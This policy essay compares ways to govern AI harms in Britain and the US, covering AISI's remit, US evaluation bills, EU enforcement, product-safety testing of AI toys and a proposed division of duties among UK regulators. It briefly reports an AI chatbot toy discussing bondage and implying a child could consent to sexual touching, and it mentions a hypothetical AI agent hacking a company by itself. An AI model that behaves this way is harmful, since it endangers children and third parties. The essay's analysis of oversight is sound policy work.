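Evaluators can only advise on subjects they study. In his February 2025 statement on AISI, Peter Kyle argued that Britain had to manage AI's risks to get its economic benefits, and that national security and protection from crime would continue to guide the approach. A security focus let the institute draw on the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. Kyle named other programmes for bias, which were the Fairness Innovation Challenge and his department's work on AI assurance (ways to check that AI systems are trustworthy).

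The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected at the time that the government had explicitly removed bias from AISI's scope. The programmes Kyle named do not fully answer this objection. One supports people who develop remedies for bias and the other helps organisations adopt AI safely, but neither gives government testers access to unreleased models. If AISI drops a subject, no other British body can examine it with the same access.

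The critics are right about bias, but their objection is weaker for the harms discussed here. The institute still works on fraud, CSAM and chatbots' influence on users, so the main gap is sexual images of adults. Ministers could name intimate image abuse as part of the criminal misuse team's work. Because this abuse is a crime, the change would fit the security remit without reopening the argument about bias.

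### Evaluators with power over releases

Developers' promises of access have already proved unreliable. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 the Commons science committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused the UK institute early access and to publish the developer's reasons.

Two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, proposed a much stronger plan in a 2025 bill that would bar developers from putting an advanced AI system on the market until it met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Energy Department would run the testing programme, which would include attacks on the model and evaluations by outside parties. The programme would also supply Congress with data for future oversight, according to the bill's text, U.S. Congress'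 *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that, a year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation.

Fixing a model before release protects everyone at once, and with an open-weight model it may be the only way to fix every copy. An evaluator with legal powers could also require developers to make the fix, whereas AISI can only advise.

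But a gate needs a reliable test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework. It argues that the blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. This objection is weaker for intimate image abuse, where failures are easy to count, than for emotional dependence, which nobody knows how to measure before a product has users.

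The number of models is another difficulty. If, for example, a full test took four people three weeks, or 12 weeks of staff time, an evaluator with 100 technical staff, each working 44 weeks a year, could run about 367 tests a year (4,400 ÷ 12). That would probably cover every major release by the leading laboratories, but Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, so a law requiring full tests would have to exempt nearly all of them.

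Legislators usually decide which models to regulate by setting a threshold for computing power or spending, which exempts most of the models behind nudification apps. A better threshold for nudified images would depend on what a model does. Parliament could require a short test of any model released for editing realistic photographs of people, whatever its size. Anonymous uploaders would ignore the requirement, but sites that host models could refuse any model without a test result.

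Approval would also have to cover important changes to the product, such as X's picture-editing feature, and popular chatbots change often.

### One authority that tests and enforces

The EU's AI Office can both evaluate a general-purpose model and punish its developer. A tester who finds a serious failure can tell an enforcement officer in the same organisation without first checking whether the law allows it. The office is only a partial example of combining these roles, because national authorities handle most small apps and data protection authorities keep their own powers. By early December, it had held its enforcement powers over models for only four months. Ritchie and colleagues propose a narrower body for Britain, a flexible regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development.

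By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three proposals for a similar authority inside the Commerce Department. None is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Proposal | Who would test | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Models must meet government standards; the commerce secretary can block a release |
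| MONITOR Act, by Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards |

Political support for strict rules has grown quickly. On 16 September a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

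None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that a June House draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. Jacobs now calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Preserving state laws matters a good deal to families because those laws have done more about companion chatbots than federal ones.

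The authorities these bills would create might do little about deepfakes, companion chatbots or scams. The July version of Trahan's bill set the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as California's frontier law, so it too would miss harms that happen one person at a time (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Only developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years had to undergo an annual independent audit, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised the bill, but a nudification app would be very unlikely to reach limits like these.

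The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That fits an AI agent that hacks a company by itself, but it fits the colleague's case poorly because the app did what the man asked. It also may not help the lonely fourteen-year-old, who is the chatbot's user rather than a third party.

In June, Schiff and the Republican senator John Curtis proposed a separate bill on chatbot harm to children, with design safeguards and parental settings, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026). The September coalition likewise left extra safety rules for child chatbots out of its minimum demands. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has come closer to combining the two subjects. Her six principles address "catastrophic risks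 and other AI harms" and include a federal role in testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

A single authority would also take time to build. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, so its main duties would not begin until June 2028 even if Congress passed it this month. The commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect much sooner. Staffing would also be expensive. The June House draft set aside $100 million for the federal evaluator to write voluntary standards and guidelines, and placing inspectors inside companies would probably require many more people.

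Concentrating the work in one body also means that one political change can disrupt all of it. If the US evaluator had been the only body policing deepfakes, chatbots and scams, its recent upheaval would have disrupted work on all three. A weak authority could even be worse than none. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill circulated by Anthropic would make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

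### Chatbots as consumer products

The most vivid example in favour of product safety law is an AI chatbot toy, a plush bunny sold through Amazon and eBay for children aged three and over. When a campaign group asked it innocent questions that a young child might ask, it talked about bondage and appeared to imply that a child could consent to sexual touching by an adult. It was one of at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing, according to *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026).

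On 20 November, 52 MPs and peers led by Baroness Finlay asked the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, to use his existing powers to stop sales of AI chatbot toys to children until they are proven safe. Mortimer (2026) reports in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* that Amazon removed the bunny and reprinted its children's Christmas catalogue with a page of AI toys removed, and that the government said it was "urgently investigating". The parent-led group Set@16 said the bunny was off sale for only about 48 hours.

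Under product safety law, a regulator does not have to show that the bunny searches the web or lets users share content, and it can act against an importer or a shop if the maker is abroad. British authorities can suspend sales of unsafe products and order recalls. Toy makers must show that a toy is safe before selling it. They can generally check it themselves if official standards cover its risks, and otherwise need an independent body to examine it. But the familiar standards deal with choking, fire and toxic paint, so someone would first have to write a standard for conversation.

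Testing a talking toy thoroughly is manageable. Suppose the standard allows at most one seriously harmful reply in 10,000. By the reasoning used earlier for the image app, a tester needs about 30,000 replies without a failure to be 95% confident that a toy meets that standard. At ten seconds a reply, this takes about 83 hours, and a machine could do most of it. Testing all 28 toys every week would take about 2,300 hours, or 14 machines running day and night.

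The toys might need testing that often because their makers can replace the AI model at any time, so a teddy bear's conversation may change overnight even though its physical parts stay the same. An approval would therefore have to apply to a particular version, and the maker would have to report important changes. Testing with short questions would miss faults that appear only after a child has talked to the toy for weeks.

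The parliamentarians asked only about toys. Applying the same rule to every chatbot would be a much larger step, because general chatbots have no obvious list of uses to test and no importer or shop that can stop a sale. It would be more reasonable to extend the rule next to companion chatbots sold to children, because the company knows who its customers are and what the product is for. It could show before launch that, on children's accounts, the chatbot blocks sexual role-play and responds properly to talk of suicide.

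### How the plans would handle three cases

| | Regulators lead | Evaluators control releases | One AI authority | Product approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts first? | A regulator, usually after complaints | An evaluator, before release | The authority, before release for the models it covers | The maker, before sale |
| Who can compel evidence? | Regulators, from services their laws cover | The evaluator, from developers of covered models | The authority, from developers and perhaps services | Product safety authorities, from makers and sellers |
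| Who answers to victims? | eSafety in Australia; Ofcom only collects reports | Nobody | Nobody, unless the law adds a complaints service | The seller, mainly through refunds and recalls |
| What about open-weight models? | Pressure on apps and hosting sites | One chance, before a known developer publishes | The same chance, and perhaps pressure on hosting sites | Covers a toy that contains one, but not a downloaded file |
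| What does it cost? | Few new staff; long delays after harm | Many expert testers; some releases wait | The most new staff; a year or more to set up | Little for each toy; too much for every chatbot |

The deepfake app's owner is anonymous and runs an altered open-weight model. An evaluator could have tested the original model before its release, but not the altered one. Product approval would not stop a seller who hides. A regulator can at least go to the app store, the website's host and the payment company. The first plan therefore does best here, even though the app may reopen under another name.

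A companion chatbot has a known owner that has money and keeps records. A pre-launch check could find sexual role-play or a character that poses as a doctor. Regulators would still have to watch for users becoming dependent on the chatbot, because the signs appear in months of usage records. For companion chatbots, approval before launch followed by supervision would work better than either alone.

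The voice-clone scam is the hardest of the three cases. A caller uses free software on his own laptop to imitate a grandson, claims to have been arrested and asks the grandmother for money. Once copies of the software are circulating, no release test or product approval can stop him. The grandmother's bank has the last chance to stop the transfer, and financial regulators decide how hard it must try. A single AI authority could not regulate the payment unless it also took over banking rules, which none of the three American proposals appears to attempt.

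### When two investigations are better than one

People who favour a single authority often complain about duplication, and some of it is plainly wasteful and does nothing for the women in the pictures. If Ofcom, the ICO, the European Commission and the Irish data protection authority each draft separate questions about Grok's safeguards, X's lawyers have to answer in four formats, and four sets of officials have to work out whether the answers agree.

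One remedy would be for the company to give every authority the same dated record of its safeguards, its own tests, the number of images and each change it made. The company would also consent to the authorities discussing that record with each other, which would remove one of the main legal obstacles in Britain. Companies would have a reason to agree, because answering once takes less work than answering each authority separately. Each authority would keep its power to ask more questions, since any omission from the shared record would affect everyone who relies on it.

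A second check can be useful when it is made under a different law. The ICO can examine private Grok pictures that Ofcom cannot, and the police can pursue the man who asked for one. These investigations share some facts but can lead to different remedies. A second authority can also act when the first is slow or lacks powers. Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika when few governments had any rules for companion chatbots.

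A second test can also catch what the first missed. Suppose two testers each have a 30% chance of overlooking a fault. If they work independently, the chance that both overlook it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the second tester copies the first's prompts, both will tend to overlook the same fault, and the chance stays close to 30%. So authorities should share facts about the company freely but design some of their tests separately.

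When responsibilities overlap, a company may face two penalties for much the same conduct, or two orders that conflict. Each body may also wait for another to act, which is harder to notice. Naming a lead body for each problem reduces these risks without taking away anyone else's powers. The others should open their own case only if they could order something the lead cannot, or catch a mistake the lead is likely to make.

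### A proposed division for the UK

The fairest reading of these arguments supports combining the plans. Regulators should lead wherever there is a service, a sale or a payment, because they can compel evidence and order changes. Evaluators should lead on faults in models, but should not have a veto over every release. Toys and companion chatbots made for children should need a safety check before sale.

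Ofcom should also have one limited power from the second plan, which is to require a developer to let AISI test a model when several products built on it fail in the same way. AISI would still depend on developers' goodwill for most of its work, but not in cases where people are already being hurt.

The table applies this to UK bodies. The Office for Product Safety and Standards, which oversees the safety of most consumer goods, would deal with toys.

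| Harm and stage | Lead | Support | When the lead hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes: model | AISI | Ofcom and the ICO | The developer misses a repair deadline: Ofcom, or the ICO where Ofcom has no power |
| Sexual deepfakes: service | Ofcom; the ICO for apps outside the Online Safety Act | AISI | Two apps on one model fail in the same way: AISI tests the model |
| Sexual deepfakes: distribution | Ofcom | Police; the Internet Watch Foundation for CSAM | Evidence identifies the person who made or shared the image: police |
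| Chatbot harm to minors: model | AISI | Ofcom | The fault persists in a product that children use: Ofcom |
| Chatbot harm to minors: service | Ofcom; the Office for Product Safety and Standards for toys | The ICO | The chatbot claims to diagnose or treat an illness: the medicines regulator |
| Chatbot harm to minors: after the conversation | Child protection services, or a coroner after a death | Ofcom | Chat records suggest a risk to other children: Ofcom |
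| Fraud: model | AISI | City of London Police | The model still runs scams on request after the repair deadline: Ofcom |
| Fraud: service | Ofcom, once ministers extend the Act | City of London Police | Accounts show the pattern of a criminal gang: police |
| Fraud: distribution | Financial regulators for payments; Ofcom for calls and adverts | City of London Police | Banks or victims repeatedly identify the same tool: Ofcom |

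The proposal's weakest point is that Ofcom appears in every row, yet it has only about 60 AI specialists for all the services it supervises. Without more staff, work could still back up at Ofcom even if responsibilities are clearly divided.

Several rows also depend on legal powers or skills that the lead body does not yet have. Ofcom cannot lead on fraud through a private chatbot, or on many of the one-to-one chatbots children use, until ministers use their power to extend the Online Safety Act. AISI had tested criminal misuse only in text when it last described that work, so it would need new skills before it could lead on image models. A repair deadline also cannot fix copies of an open-weight model on people's laptops.

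The handovers could also fail, because each one requires an official to notice a pattern, recognise that another body is responsible for it and send it on, and busy officials often don't. Victims can't be expected to understand the stages, so whichever body the colleague contacts first should pass on her complaint and tell her who has it. Even then, Britain would have no body like eSafety that could get the picture taken down for her.
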